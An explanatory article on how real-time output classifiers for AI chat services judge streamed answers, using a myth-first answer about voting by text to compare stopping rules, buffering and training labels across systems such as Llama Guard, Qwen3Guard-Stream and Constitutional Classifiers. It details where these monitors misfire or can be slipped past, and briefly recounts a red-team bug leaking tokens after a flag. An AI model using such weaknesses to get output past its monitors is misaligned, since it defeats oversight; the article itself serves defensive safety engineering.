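# How real-time output filters handle answers that state a false claim before refuting it

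## How an answer is checked while it is still being written

AI chat services usually stream an answer, sending it to the user piece by piece while the language model is still writing it. Many services also run a classifier, a separate model that checks the answer against a list of content rules and can stop it if it breaks one. With streaming, the classifier has to judge the answer before it is complete. This makes little difference for most answers but a large one for an answer that repeats a false claim before refuting it, because for a moment the text on the screen contains only the false claim.

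A language model writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It picks each token based on all the text before it. The part of the answer written so far is called a prefix. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* explains that without streaming, the service generates the entire output before sending any of it, so a long answer can mean a long wait. Streaming avoids this wait by sending text as it is generated, but it makes moderation harder. OpenAI warns developers that partial text may be more difficult to evaluate, and its own moderation scores arrive only once the output is complete.

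A full-response check is one judgement on the finished answer. A streaming classifier judges prefixes during generation and can end the answer early. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, treat these as the two ends of one schedule. For an answer of $T$ tokens, a token-by-token classifier checks at positions $1, 2, \dots, T$, while a full-response check looks once, at $T$. (Their own system sits in between and checks at the end of each sentence.) At each check the classifier estimates the probability of a violation, given the user's question $x$ and the prefix $y_{\le t}$, and flags the text if

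$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, y_{\le t}) \ge \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold that the operator sets. Early checks catch a violation soon but have little context. A check at $T$ has all the context, but it leaves the service with a choice that Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, describe as undesirable either way: hold the answer back until the check finishes, or show text before there is a verdict on it.

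A classifier can flag an acceptable answer, which is a false positive, or let a violating one through, which is a miss. Meta's model card *Llama-Guard-3-8B* reports that Llama Guard 3, an openly available classifier, flagged 4.0 percent of acceptable answers and missed about 7 percent of violating ones on Meta's internal English test. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

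Streaming gives the classifier more chances to be wrong about the same answer. Yu and colleagues therefore use a streaming false-positive rate, the share of acceptable answers that the classifier flags at any prefix, even if the finished answer would pass. The number of checks matters here. If a classifier wrongly flagged one prefix in a thousand, and its errors at different prefixes were independent, 120 checks would give an acceptable answer an 11 percent chance of a wrong stop. (The errors are not independent. Neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token, so mistakes bunch together and the real figure should be lower.)

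### The voting example

Suppose a user asks about voting by text message, and the answer begins, "You can cast your vote by text message, according to a post that has spread this week. The post is false." The rest explains how to vote. This is a myth-first answer, which states a false claim and then refutes it. Assume that the model writes 50 tokens a second and that the answer is 120 tokens long, with the claim complete at token 10, the attribution at token 20 and the refutation at token 30. These are round numbers, not a particular tokenizer's counts.

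| Prefix ends at | Time | What the prefix adds | Verdict on the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 10 | 0.2 s | The claim that you can vote by text message | A false statement about how to vote |
| Token 20 | 0.4 s | The attribution to a post | A report of a claim, with no word on whether it is true |
| Token 30 | 0.6 s | "The post is false." | A refutation, acceptable under most rules |
| Token 120 | 2.4 s | The actual ways to vote | Acceptable under most rules |

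In the voting answer, the verdict changes from acceptable to violating and then, 0.4 seconds later, changes back. For most violations it changes at most once, from acceptable to violating. For example, once a text contains working instructions for a weapon, no later sentence can make it acceptable. A token-by-token classifier reaches the bare claim at token 10. A check at each sentence end would first run at token 20, when the attribution is already in place but the refutation is not.

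Filters for harmful content have a similar problem. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how to overdose", a phrase that a streaming classifier may block at its last word even when the text is about preventing overdoses. That phrase is ambiguous, so a cautious reader would wait for more text. "You can cast your vote by text message" is different because it is already a complete, false sentence. A classifier that flags it is right about the text so far but wrong about an answer that goes on to refute it.

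Classifiers that judge an answer before it is complete score only slightly lower on standard tests. Qwen (2025), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, built its classifier Qwen3Guard in a full-response variant and a token-by-token (streaming) variant and ran both on the same benchmarks. On English answers, the largest full-response model had an average F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and misses, out of 100) of 83.9, against 81.1 for the streaming one. But these benchmarks cover harmful content in general, and a classifier can lose little on average while doing badly on the rare answers whose verdict changes back. The small gap is therefore weak evidence of how well streaming classifiers handle myth-first answers.

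A fact-first answer gives the same information in the other order: "No US state lets you vote by text message. A post that has spread this week claims otherwise, and it is false." Because the answer begins with the denial, no prefix of it asserts the false claim, so a streaming classifier and a full-response check should reach the same result.

The classifier cannot safely assume at token 10 that a refutation will follow, because some answers with that opening never reach one. In February 2024 Burke, in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading and could keep voters*, reported for the Associated Press on a test in which Meta's model Llama 2 told a user that Californians can vote by text through a service called "Vote by Text", which did not exist. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, from Proof News, the outlet that co-authored the study, adds that voting by text was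 not legal anywhere in the United States. Llama 2 is now an old model, but the case shows that a plain error and the start of a refutation can have the same first ten tokens.

In an intermediate case, the model makes the error itself and then corrects it: "You can vote by text message. Actually, that is wrong, no state allows it." On the page, this looks much like the voting answer, but that answer is a planned refutation of someone else's claim. In a planned refutation, the claim often appears in the user's question, which the classifier can read, and the developer can instruct the model to put the fact first. Neither option helps with a self-correction. The model is making a mistake when it writes the false sentence, and nothing guarantees that a correction will follow. Stopping the output at token 10 is therefore much easier to defend in this case than in a planned refutation, where it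 cuts off a correct answer.

Current models often set out to refute false claims, but they also still make errors of their own. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, collected 2,400 answers from six leading models in June 2026. Some of the questions were built on false or misleading claims about elections in ten US states. All six models refuted the claims at high rates in English, and none affirmed them more than 4 percent of the time. But on ordinary voter questions in English, 12 percent of answers were outdated or inaccurate enough to mislead a voter, and Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

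The study has limits as evidence about filters. Its coding scheme records whether an answer refutes the claim but not where the refutation appears, so it does not count answers that state the myth first. De la Fuente and colleagues also queried five of the six models through developer interfaces, which do not necessarily have the consumer products' content filters, so the answers they collected may differ from what users see.

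### Which rules cover false claims

A classifier of this kind checks for forbidden categories of content rather than for truth in general, and many classifiers have no category for false statements. OpenAI's moderation model for developers covers harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The standard filters described in Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*, for models on its Azure cloud, cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The voting answer and Llama 2's error should both pass either filter at every prefix, because neither falls into a listed category.

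Anthropic runs classifiers on its own recent models. Its *Refusals and fallback* lists four specific categories that they cover, which are cyber harm such as malware, biological harm such as dangerous lab methods, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. A fifth category, for general harms, covers the remaining areas of Anthropic's usage policy. None of the four specific categories concerns false claims, although the general one could in principle include some. A later sentence cannot undo the harm of providing malware or lab protocols, so stopping an answer early looks better for them than for a misconception.

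Llama Guard 3 is the clearest exception. Its elections category covers answers that "contain factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", including the time, place or manner of voting. The claim at token 10 fits this category. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* lists the same wording for the model's April 2025 successor. Llama Guard 3 also has a defamation category for statements "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". Its specialized advice category includes answers that present dangerous activities or objects as safe.

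Llama Guard's categories for violent crime, weapons and self-harm apply to answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse" the conduct, and an answer that refutes something does not endorse it. The elections category, however, applies to answers that "contain" incorrect information. Read literally, this includes the voting answer, which still contains the false sentence at token 120, so even a full-response check could flag it. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, so the wording does not settle how it behaves in practice. Waiting for the full answer prevents wrong stops caused by checking too early, but not any caused by the rule itself.

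Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Guard 3*, shows the prompt given to the classifier, which contains a list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to return "safe" or "unsafe" for the last message only. Developers may substitute their own category descriptions, and one could write a rule against answers that assert false claims about voting, rather than all answers that contain them. However, the template has no field for marking a message as unfinished, so a developer who sends only the start of an answer, such as the first ten tokens, is asking the classifier to judge it as if it were the whole answer.

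To enforce a rule about facts, a classifier also needs accurate factual information. Meta cautions that the elections and defamation categories may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where these categories matter a great deal. This caution seems reasonable, since the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that full-sized chat models with web search still gave outdated answers about voting. A small classifier that relies on its training data will probably do no better, and it may flag a correct statement of a law that changed last month.

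Qwen3Guard's nearest category is "Politically Sensitive Topics", which covers the "deliberate creation or spread of false information" about history, public figures or "government actions" when the information is provably wrong and could deceive the public or harm society. This is narrower than Llama Guard's rule in requiring intent, which a ten-token prefix does not show. It is debatable whether a claim about voting methods concerns "government actions".

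Qwen's tests show how much a filter's results depend on its policy. On an in-house set of Chinese answers on politically sensitive topics, the largest full-response Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 90.4 in its strict mode, compared with 28.0 for Llama Guard 3. Qwen wrote both Qwen3Guard's policy and the test, so the gap probably reflects the difference between the two policies more than the quality of the classifiers.

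Cloud providers also sell a check that sounds closer to fact-checking. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service that compares an answer with source documents that the developer supplies. If the source dates the Battle of Hastings to 1066 and the answer says 1065, the service flags the answer and can return a corrected sentence. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a similar Amazon product, which scores whether an answer is "factually accurate based on the source" and treats any new information as ungrounded.

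In both cases, the filter checks the answer against the document the developer supplies, not against the facts. If the developer supplies an election office's page on how to vote, the claim at token 10 should fail. On a strict reading, the remark about a post that has spread this week might fail too, because the page does not mention the post. If the developer supplies the false post, the claim passes.

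### Five designs

A service that does enforce a rule against false claims can handle the voting answer in five ways.

- It can stop the answer at the earliest prefix that already breaks a rule, an approach known as boundary detection, which here means at token 10.
- It can keep new text in a buffer, where the user cannot see it, and release it only after a check, as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes for its default mode.
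- It can show text at once and remove or replace it if a later check fails, which is retraction.
- It can score each prefix by how harmful its likely continuations are, the forecasting approach of Kavumba and colleagues, so that a prefix on its way to a refutation might pass.
- It can stop the first model and let a second one carry on from the partial answer, a fallback continuation, which Anthropic offers to developers.

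The choice among these designs depends partly on how often a streaming classifier wrongly stops an answer that refutes a false claim. If this is rare, stopping at once loses few good answers, and the added complexity of the other four designs is hard to justify. Most of the available measurements come from tests on harmful content, so applying them to misconceptions requires further argument. The choice also depends on what a reader believes after seeing the claim without its correction, either because the answer stopped at token 10 or because the service withdrew the text a second later.

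## Stopping at the first text that breaks a rule

Boundary detection would stop the voting answer at token 10, which is unhelpful. But developers choose this design mostly for other content, where they have good reasons to use it.

One reason is that a disclaimer often comes too late. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for four things at once, including a way into someone else's private email. The model lists the steps and then adds a note calling them "illegitimate and deeply unethical", but the user already has the steps by then.

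The other reason to stop immediately is to limit how much of the violation the reader sees, and even a short delay can matter. Anthropic paid outside testers to attack an early version of its classifiers, and one tester's report looked at first like a universal attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a bug that let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, slightly more than the length of the whole voting answer.

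### What a later sentence can repair

Neither reason fully applies to a false claim. Instructions and leaked home addresses do harm by enabling the reader to do something, and a disclaimer does not take that ability away. A false claim does harm when the reader believes it, and a later sentence can change that belief, although how well corrections work is an empirical question.

(The line runs between harms, not between topics. A warning that a popular cleaning tip produces toxic gas corrects a false belief, but it also tells the reader how to produce the gas.)

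The exposure argument reverses for the voting answer, because the 20 tokens after the boundary correct the false claim. In a set of dangerous instructions, each token after the boundary adds harm. A service that stops the voting answer at token 10 and leaves the text on the screen shows the user only the false claim, which is worse than running no classifier. Checking each token before sending it, as *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does, hardly helps, because it holds back only the token that changes the classifier's verdict. The user would still read "You can cast your vote by text", without the word "message".

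There is still a case for stopping when no refutation is coming. In Llama 2's answer about "Vote by Text", a stop at token 10 would have left the false claim standing but cut off the made-up details. Suppose a bare claim left on the screen does harm $h$, a full uncorrected error does harm $H$, and a refuted claim does harm $r$, with $r < h < H$. If a share $q$ of answers with this opening go on to refute it, letting them continue is better when

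$$q r + (1-q)H < h, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{H-h}{H-r}$$

With $h = 1$, $H = 2$ and $r = 0.2$, continuing is better than stopping if at least 56 percent of such answers refute the claim. If the full error is five times as bad as the bare claim, the threshold rises to 83 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the value of the rest of the answer, which would lower the threshold.

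The value of $q$ can't be inferred from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's finding that no model affirmed the false election claims in its questions more than 4 percent of the time, because refuting answers often put the fact first, while affirming ones nearly always open with the claim. If 90 percent of answers refute the claim, 5 percent of those open with the bare claim, and 4 percent of all answers affirm it, then $q$ is only about 53 percent. Nobody seems to have measured the share of refutations that open with the bare claim, and the case for or against immediate stopping depends heavily on it.

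The classifiers in this section all target either harmful content in general or weapons in particular, so the claims below about the voting answer are inferred from how the classifiers work, not from tests.

### Counting harmful words

Many services take a classifier trained on complete answers and run it on prefixes. Li and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model they had trained as a classifier. It flagged 6.7 percent of acceptable answers when it read them whole. When it judged the same answers prefix by prefix, it flagged 36.8 percent, even though it stopped an answer only after ten unsafe verdicts. Smaller versions of the model also got worse, but by less. A developer who sends partial answers to Llama Guard 3 will probably see a similar drop in accuracy.

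Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual words. The labels come from FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with answers, of which 12,837 answers are harmful and 16,245 benign. Li and colleagues first tried two direct ways of finding harmful words. They compared how likely each word was under a safety-trained model and an uncensored one, and they asked GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the text became harmless. Neither gave labels they trusted, so they settled on a rule of thumb:

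1. A language model splits the answer into sentences and marks each one as harmful or harmless.
2. In a harmful sentence, the nouns, verbs and adjectives count as harmful.
3. All other words count as harmless.

Between the first two steps, Li and colleagues filtered the benign answers, keeping one only if the language model had marked every sentence in it as harmless. This removes answers that are acceptable as a whole but contain a sentence that looks harmful in isolation, as a myth-first answer may. The benign set shrank from 29,564 answers to 16,245, and this filter is the only step in their account that would remove any. It is unclear how many of the removed answers were refutations, but the monitor had little chance to learn from them, and the test set, which comes from the same data, has few that could reveal its mistakes.

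The monitor itself gives each token $j$ a harmfulness score $c_j$. Its training also includes a scorer for the whole answer and a term that pushes the two to agree, on the assumption that "harmful tokens only exist in harmful responses". When the monitor runs, it uses the delay-$k$ rule, which stops the answer at the first token $i$ where

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathbb{1}[c_j \ge \theta] \ge k$$

It counts the tokens that score above the threshold $\theta$ and stops when the count reaches $k$. As $k$ goes from 1 to 10, precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) rises from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful answers caught) falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. The best value of $k$ was 4 for all three sizes of the monitor.

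At that setting, the largest monitor flagged 2.3 percent of acceptable answers and missed 2.8 percent of harmful ones. On average it needed only the first 18 percent of a harmful answer. It caught about half of them within the first 10 percent and over 80 percent within the first 30 percent. Such early detection is impressive for content that later text can't correct, but in the voting answer, 18 percent is about 22 tokens, which is after the attribution and before the refutation.

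In the voting answer, the claim "You can cast your vote by text message" has four content words ("cast", "vote", "text" and "message"). If the monitor scores all four as harmful, the count reaches 4 on the last word of the claim and the answer stops at token 10. With $k = 5$, the answer would continue past the claim and reach the refutation unless the monitor flagged a word in the attribution.

Raising $k$ does not reliably fix this, though, because the count never goes down. The four words already counted still count after the answer says "The post is false". An answer that refutes three election myths in turn could collect twelve harmful words and fail even at $k = 10$, although it refutes each claim soon after stating it. Resetting the count after a refutation would avoid this, but the monitor would have to recognise refutations, and its training does little to encourage that. Li and colleagues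 did find that it attends to words such as "However". Their example is an answer that condemns poaching and then, after "However", explains how to do it, whereas a myth-first answer puts the harmful words before the turn.

### Two unsafe verdicts in a row

Qwen's streaming classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has two classification heads, which are small output layers on top of a shared language model. One classifies the user's prompt once it is complete, and the other classifies the answer at every token. Both output a risk level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm.

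To train the answer head, Qwen needed to find the token at which each unsafe answer becomes unsafe. For each prefix of an answer, several language models wrote continuations, and the full-response version of Qwen3Guard judged the completed answers. If it judged at least 85 percent of them unsafe or controversial, the prefix became a candidate. A much larger model then read only the prefix, with instructions not to guess what would follow, and decided whether it was already unsafe. The boundary is the first token at which the prefix fails both tests. Qwen gave that token and all later ones the label of the whole answer, and labeled all earlier tokens safe.

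The continuation test gives correctable content some protection. Take Llama 2's error, cut off at token 10, and suppose the other models write 20 continuations. If four of them turn round and refute the claim, only 80 percent fail, and token 10 is not the boundary. The label then moves to a later point, perhaps where the answer names the invented service. But the result depends on which models write the continuations, and a model that has just read a flat assertion may well carry on in the same vein. (Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard uses such continuations more directly, as the score itself.)

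The second step is there because continuations can make a harmless prefix look harmful. Some models produce harmful text from almost any opening on a dangerous topic, and the Qwen team did not want to blame the opening for that. This safeguard doesn't help when an answer states a false claim before refuting it. A judge that reads "You can cast your vote by text message" and is not allowed to consider what might follow should call it false.

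An operator can run the classifier in strict mode, which treats "controversial" cases as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. Qwen created the "controversial" label by training models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and marking the cases on which they disagreed. On English answers, the largest streaming model's scores in the two modes differ by less than two points. On Qwen's Chinese test of politically sensitive answers, the category closest to false claims about voting, the same model's F1 falls from 90.9 in strict mode to 70.5 in loose mode. The full-response model loses only about five points on that test. Loose mode would probably let through more refutations, but these results suggest it would also let through many actual falsehoods.

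Qwen also uses debouncing, which means that the classifier must return several unsafe verdicts in a row before the answer stops. Here the number is two. In a test on 813 answers, the first token that the classifier flagged fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the unsafe content about 86 percent of the time. (The annotators marked sentences because people agree poorly about single tokens.)

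Debouncing is good at removing isolated errors. If the classifier wrongly flags an acceptable answer at token 70 but not at token 71, the answer continues. If the classifier wrongly flagged one prefix in a thousand, with independent errors, requiring two flags in a row would cut the chance of a wrong stop over 120 tokens from 11 percent to about 0.01 percent.

The voting claim appears without its attribution in ten consecutive prefixes, so debouncing does not filter it out as an isolated error. The classifier returns its first two unsafe verdicts at tokens 10 and 11, and the filter stops the answer at the second, 0.02 seconds later than it would have without debouncing. The operator would have to require eleven unsafe verdicts in a row to let the answer through, or 21 if the classifier treats an attributed claim as unsafe until the refutation appears.

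Requiring 21 verdicts for everything would release another 20 tokens, about 15 words, of any dangerous instructions. A better option is to set the number by category. The answer head already outputs a category at every token, so an operator could keep two verdicts for weapons and require 21 for political falsehoods. Qwen used the same two-token rule throughout. How well a split rule would work depends on how reliably the classifier picks the category from ten tokens of text, and Qwen warns that the streaming model is less robust on ambiguous phrases early in an answer.

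### Reading the model's own states

Running a second language model at every token takes a lot of compute. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces that model with a small module that reads the hidden states of the model writing the answer, the numbers it computes internally at each token. The module has 20 million parameters and adds less than half a millisecond per token.

Kelp is trained only on labels for whole answers. To produce verdicts on single tokens, its training relies on the assumption that answers start out harmless and that any answer that turns harmful stays harmful. The first ten tokens of every answer count as harmless, and the last ten take the label of the whole answer. In between, the training penalises a risk score that jumps about or falls. Li, Wu and colleagues justify this by the stopping policy, under which later tokens "should not flip the assessment back"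 to safe once a prefix is unsafe. The assumption helps on ordinary harmful content. On one of their test sets, adding it to the full module raised the F1 for token-by-token stopping from 0.51 to 0.83 but hardly changed the F1 for the verdict at the last token.

A correct verdict on the voting answer's prefixes does flip back to harmless, at token 30. Kelp might let the answer through anyway, because the claim happens to fit into the ten tokens that the training always treats as harmless. Those ten tokens wouldn't cover a myth in the second paragraph. The *Kelp* paper also warns that safe closing remarks can mislead a classifier that looks only at the last token. That is a fair worry about the email-hacking answer, but a myth-first answer is acceptable because of its closing remarks.

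*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no token-level training. It starts from the full-response version of Qwen3Guard and applies a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a very large set. The method selects the features (typically 32) that respond most distinctly to unsafe text, adds up their weighted activity at each token, and stops the answer when the sum passes a threshold. Changing the policy requires selecting new features but not labelling more tokens.

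Annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers, and Fang and colleagues compared those marks with the points where each classifier stepped in. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor both tended to stop before any unsafe text had appeared, while NExT-Guard stayed close to the human marks. Fang and colleagues attribute the early stops to single keywords triggering the classifiers. This does not necessarily contradict Qwen's 86 percent, since a classifier can stop in the right sentence and still be several words early. Fang and colleagues chose answers in which the unsafe part was easy to locate, and they were testing competitors to their own system.

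If keywords are the cause, a filter could stop fact-first answers too. "No US state lets you vote by text message" contains the same keywords as the false claim, so a classifier that reacts to "vote" next to "text message" could stop it, although one that understands the sentence would not. NExT-Guard's closer timing would not help the myth-first version, because an accurate detector of false claims should flag it at token 10.

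### Anthropic's classifiers

The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues describe takes a different approach to partial answers. It is a language model with an added scoring layer, and at each token it estimates whether the *complete* answer will turn out harmful. Write $u = 1$ if the complete answer is harmful and $u = 0$ if it is not. The main part of the training loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}\big(u,\; p(u=1 \mid y_{\le t})\big)$$

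where BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from the true label. So every prefix, however short, has the final label as its target.

During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace the score at each token with the highest score so far. They do this because in real use "we cannot retract the decision to stop streaming", so a high score at token 10 counts even if the score at token 30 is low. This helps with refutations, provided that the training data contains some. An early peak in an acceptable answer is then penalized heavily, and training lowers it.

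The early prototype that the testers attacked refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for practical use. An improved version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95 percent of a large set of automated jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 14 percent for the model alone.

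That system had separate classifiers for the user's input and the output, and the output classifier did not read the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some harmful outputs look innocent unless one knows what the user asked for, so they replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the request. They did this for security, but it should also help with refutations. The claim "You can cast your vote by text message" is easier to judge after "Is this post about voting true?" than after "Write a post that keeps people from the polls," but an output-only classifier gets the same ten tokens in both cases.

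An exchange classifier takes more compute because a larger model has to read every answer. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues first screened exchanges with a lighter classifier that passed on only the suspicious ones. They then replaced the lighter classifier with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the hidden states of the model writing the answer. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

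| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a full one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and full classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 0.073 percent is so far below 0.38 because it comes from a later build of the 2025 design. Moving to the exchange classifier roughly halved refusals, and attackers also found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt. This is decent evidence that the request carries information a classifier needs. But the refusal rates are little help in judging how filters handle refutations. They include correct refusals and come from classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so a system can refuse one exchange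 in 2,000 and still be wrong about a large share of the few answers that come near its rule.

The probe also uses a form of debouncing. In training, it averages its raw scores over the last 16 tokens, so one odd token cannot trigger a flag. In use, a running average that favours recent tokens serves the same purpose. The voting claim stands alone for about 16 tokens, so this rule, unlike the two-token one, could either stop the answer or let it through. Suppose the raw score is −4 on acceptable text and +4 on a false claim. If the attribution at token 20 brings the score back down, the average peaks at +1, a probability of 73 percent. If the score stays high until the refutation, the average reaches +4, or 98 percent. A threshold of 90 percent would stop the answer only in the second case.

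### One opening with two labels

All of these classifiers learn from examples, and myth-first answers can give them the same opening text with opposite labels. The voting answer is acceptable, but an answer that starts with the same ten tokens and then explains how to register for "Vote by Text" is not.

If the target for every prefix is the final label, the mathematics settles what happens. When a share $q$ of the answers with a given opening are acceptable, the score $s$ that minimises the average loss

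$$-(1-q)\log s - q\log(1-s)$$

is $s = 1-q$, the share that are harmful. With equal numbers of both, the classifier learns to answer 0.5 throughout the opening. As a forecast this is perfectly sensible. It also means that the mix of examples in the training data, which may look nothing like real traffic, decides whether the opening crosses the threshold.

The classifiers treat the shared opening quite differently in training:

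| Classifier | Label when the answer refutes the claim | Label when it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Harmless, if the answer survives the filter | Content words harmful |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Safe | Unsafe from token 10, if 85% of continuations fail and the judge agrees |
| Kelp | Harmless | Harmless for the first ten tokens |
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Harmless | Harmful |
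| ADTGuard | Harmless | Harmful at first, then adjusted during training |

ADTGuard gives the clearest measure of how much these labels matter. It also reads hidden states, and it chooses which of the model's layers to read as the answer grows. In training, it first labels every token of a harmful answer as harmful, then in later rounds shifts the label towards the point where its risk score rose in the previous round. When Wei and colleagues switched this adjustment off, the classifier wrongly flagged 137 acceptable answers in their test and missed 10 harmful ones. With the adjustment, it wrongly flagged 38 and missed 31. So most of the false positives came from labelling harmless openings as harmful, and the adjustment that removed them led to 21 more misses. ADTGuard also penalises a falling risk score, much as Kelp does, but that penalty made almost no difference to its results. A developer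 who wanted a verdict to be able to change back from harmful to acceptable could probably drop it.

Cunningham and colleagues handle the shared opening through the loss. They weight each token by $\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged raw score and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 1. A token with a score of −4 then gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of one with a score of +4. The probe can give an opening a low score with almost no increase in the loss, even if the answer later turns harmful, as long as it raises its score once the harm appears. A confident flag in an acceptable answer increases the loss a lot.

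The argument assumes that the shared opening is harmless and that the harm comes later. That holds well enough for the registration instructions, where the probe can let the claim through and flag the invented service. The assumption fails for an answer that says "You can cast your vote by text message. Polls open at 7 a.m." and then gives correct opening hours to the end. The opening claim is the only error, and no later sentence is harmful in itself. This answer differs from the voting answer in that it never corrects the claim.

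A classifier could learn to flag false claims that go uncorrected. It would let the claim pass, wait for an attribution or a refutation, and raise its score if the text moves on without one. Training it would require many pairs of answers that share a false opening and differ only in whether they correct it, but FineHarm's filter removes answers of this kind. This approach also loses the main advantage of boundary detection, because the user has read the claim and the sentence after it by the time the classifier can tell that no correction is coming.

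## Holding text back until it has been checked

A service that holds new text in a buffer until its classifier approves it never has to retract anything. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) starts from the fact that a filter cannot recall text it has already released. A filter that detects a forbidden passage only after sending the last piece has failed, even though its classification is correct.

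When an answer states a false claim before refuting it, a buffer also makes a mistaken stop less harmful. The user never sees the claim without its refutation and isn't misled, so the harm $h$ in the earlier calculation for immediate stopping falls to zero. The user still loses a correct answer, including the part about how to vote.

Buffers differ in how much text they hold. A token buffer holds each token until the classifier has scored it, as ADTGuard does. A sentence buffer holds text until the sentence ends. A whole-answer buffer holds everything until the model has finished, so the filter can check the full response, but the answer can't be streamed. Many commercial filters hold a fixed number of characters or tokens instead.

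### SentGuard's one-sentence offset

While the model writes a sentence into a buffer, Yu and colleagues' classifier, SentGuard, checks the answer up to the end of the previous sentence. The user sees only sentences that SentGuard has already approved.

The offset saves time. A SentGuard check takes 36 milliseconds on average, and a model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 200 milliseconds for ten tokens, so every check except the last finishes while the model is still writing. Yu and colleagues simulated this on answers averaging 160 tokens in 16 pieces. The checks added 36 milliseconds to the time needed to complete an answer, compared with 576 if the model had to pause for each one. (Neither figure includes the user's wait for the first piece.)

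SentGuard's "sentences" average about ten tokens because the software also splits text at commas. The voting answer has a comma after "message", so the first check comes at token 10, on the claim alone, instead of at token 20, as it would with full sentences.

| Time | What the model has just finished | What SentGuard has judged | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 s | The claim | Nothing yet | Nothing |
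| 0.24 s | Two more tokens | The claim | The claim, if approved |
| 0.44 s | The attribution and two more tokens | The claim and the attribution | Both, if approved |
| 0.64 s | The refutation and two more tokens | All three | All three, if approved |

SentGuard classifies the false claim before the model has written the refutation. The buffer hides the claim from the user, but SentGuard still has to classify it from the same ten tokens as a classifier with no buffer. Showing each piece one step later wouldn't help, because SentGuard would still classify the claim before processing the text that follows.

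### How SentGuard learned to judge unfinished answers

Since SentGuard has to decide on the claim alone, its verdict depends on how it was trained to treat openings like this one. Yu and colleagues trained it on StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 labelled examples. Only about 8,900 are full conversations, and the rest are prefixes cut from them. Some conversations pair simulated harmful requests with safe and unsafe answers from language models, and others come from a public safety dataset. One of StreamSafe's eight categories covers false political claims and is worded much like Qwen3Guard's. Yu and colleagues give no separate results for this category, so their figures describe harmful content in general, and applying them to misconceptions is an extrapolation.

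Training had two stages. In the first, SentGuard learned to judge complete answers. The second added prefixes, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}, \qquad \lambda = 4$$

where the first term covers complete answers and the second covers prefixes. Yu and colleagues chose and labelled the prefixes as follows:

- A safe answer supplies one early prefix, which ends at a random point within the first half of the answer and no later than the sixth piece. The label is "safe".
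- An unsafe answer supplies up to two prefixes from before the first unsafe piece, labelled "safe", and up to three that end at or just after it, labelled "unsafe".
- Both kinds of answer also supply their full text.

These rules put a myth-first answer at a disadvantage. The voting answer splits into twelve ten-token pieces, so its early prefix is the bare claim only one time in six. An answer that makes the same claim and never corrects it always supplies the bare claim, labelled "unsafe". If the training data contained equal numbers of both answers, six out of seven copies of the bare claim would be labelled "unsafe", and a well-trained classifier would give the claim an "unsafe" score of about 0.86. Cutting safe and unsafe answers at the same points would bring the score back to 0.5.

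A consistency check on the labels may help refutations, though. If a prefix is labeled "unsafe", a later prefix of the same answer can't be labeled "safe" unless the annotators correct the earlier label. The labels on the voting answer can then be consistent only if its prefixes are all labeled safe or all labeled unsafe, and a developer who wants to protect refutations needs them all labeled safe.

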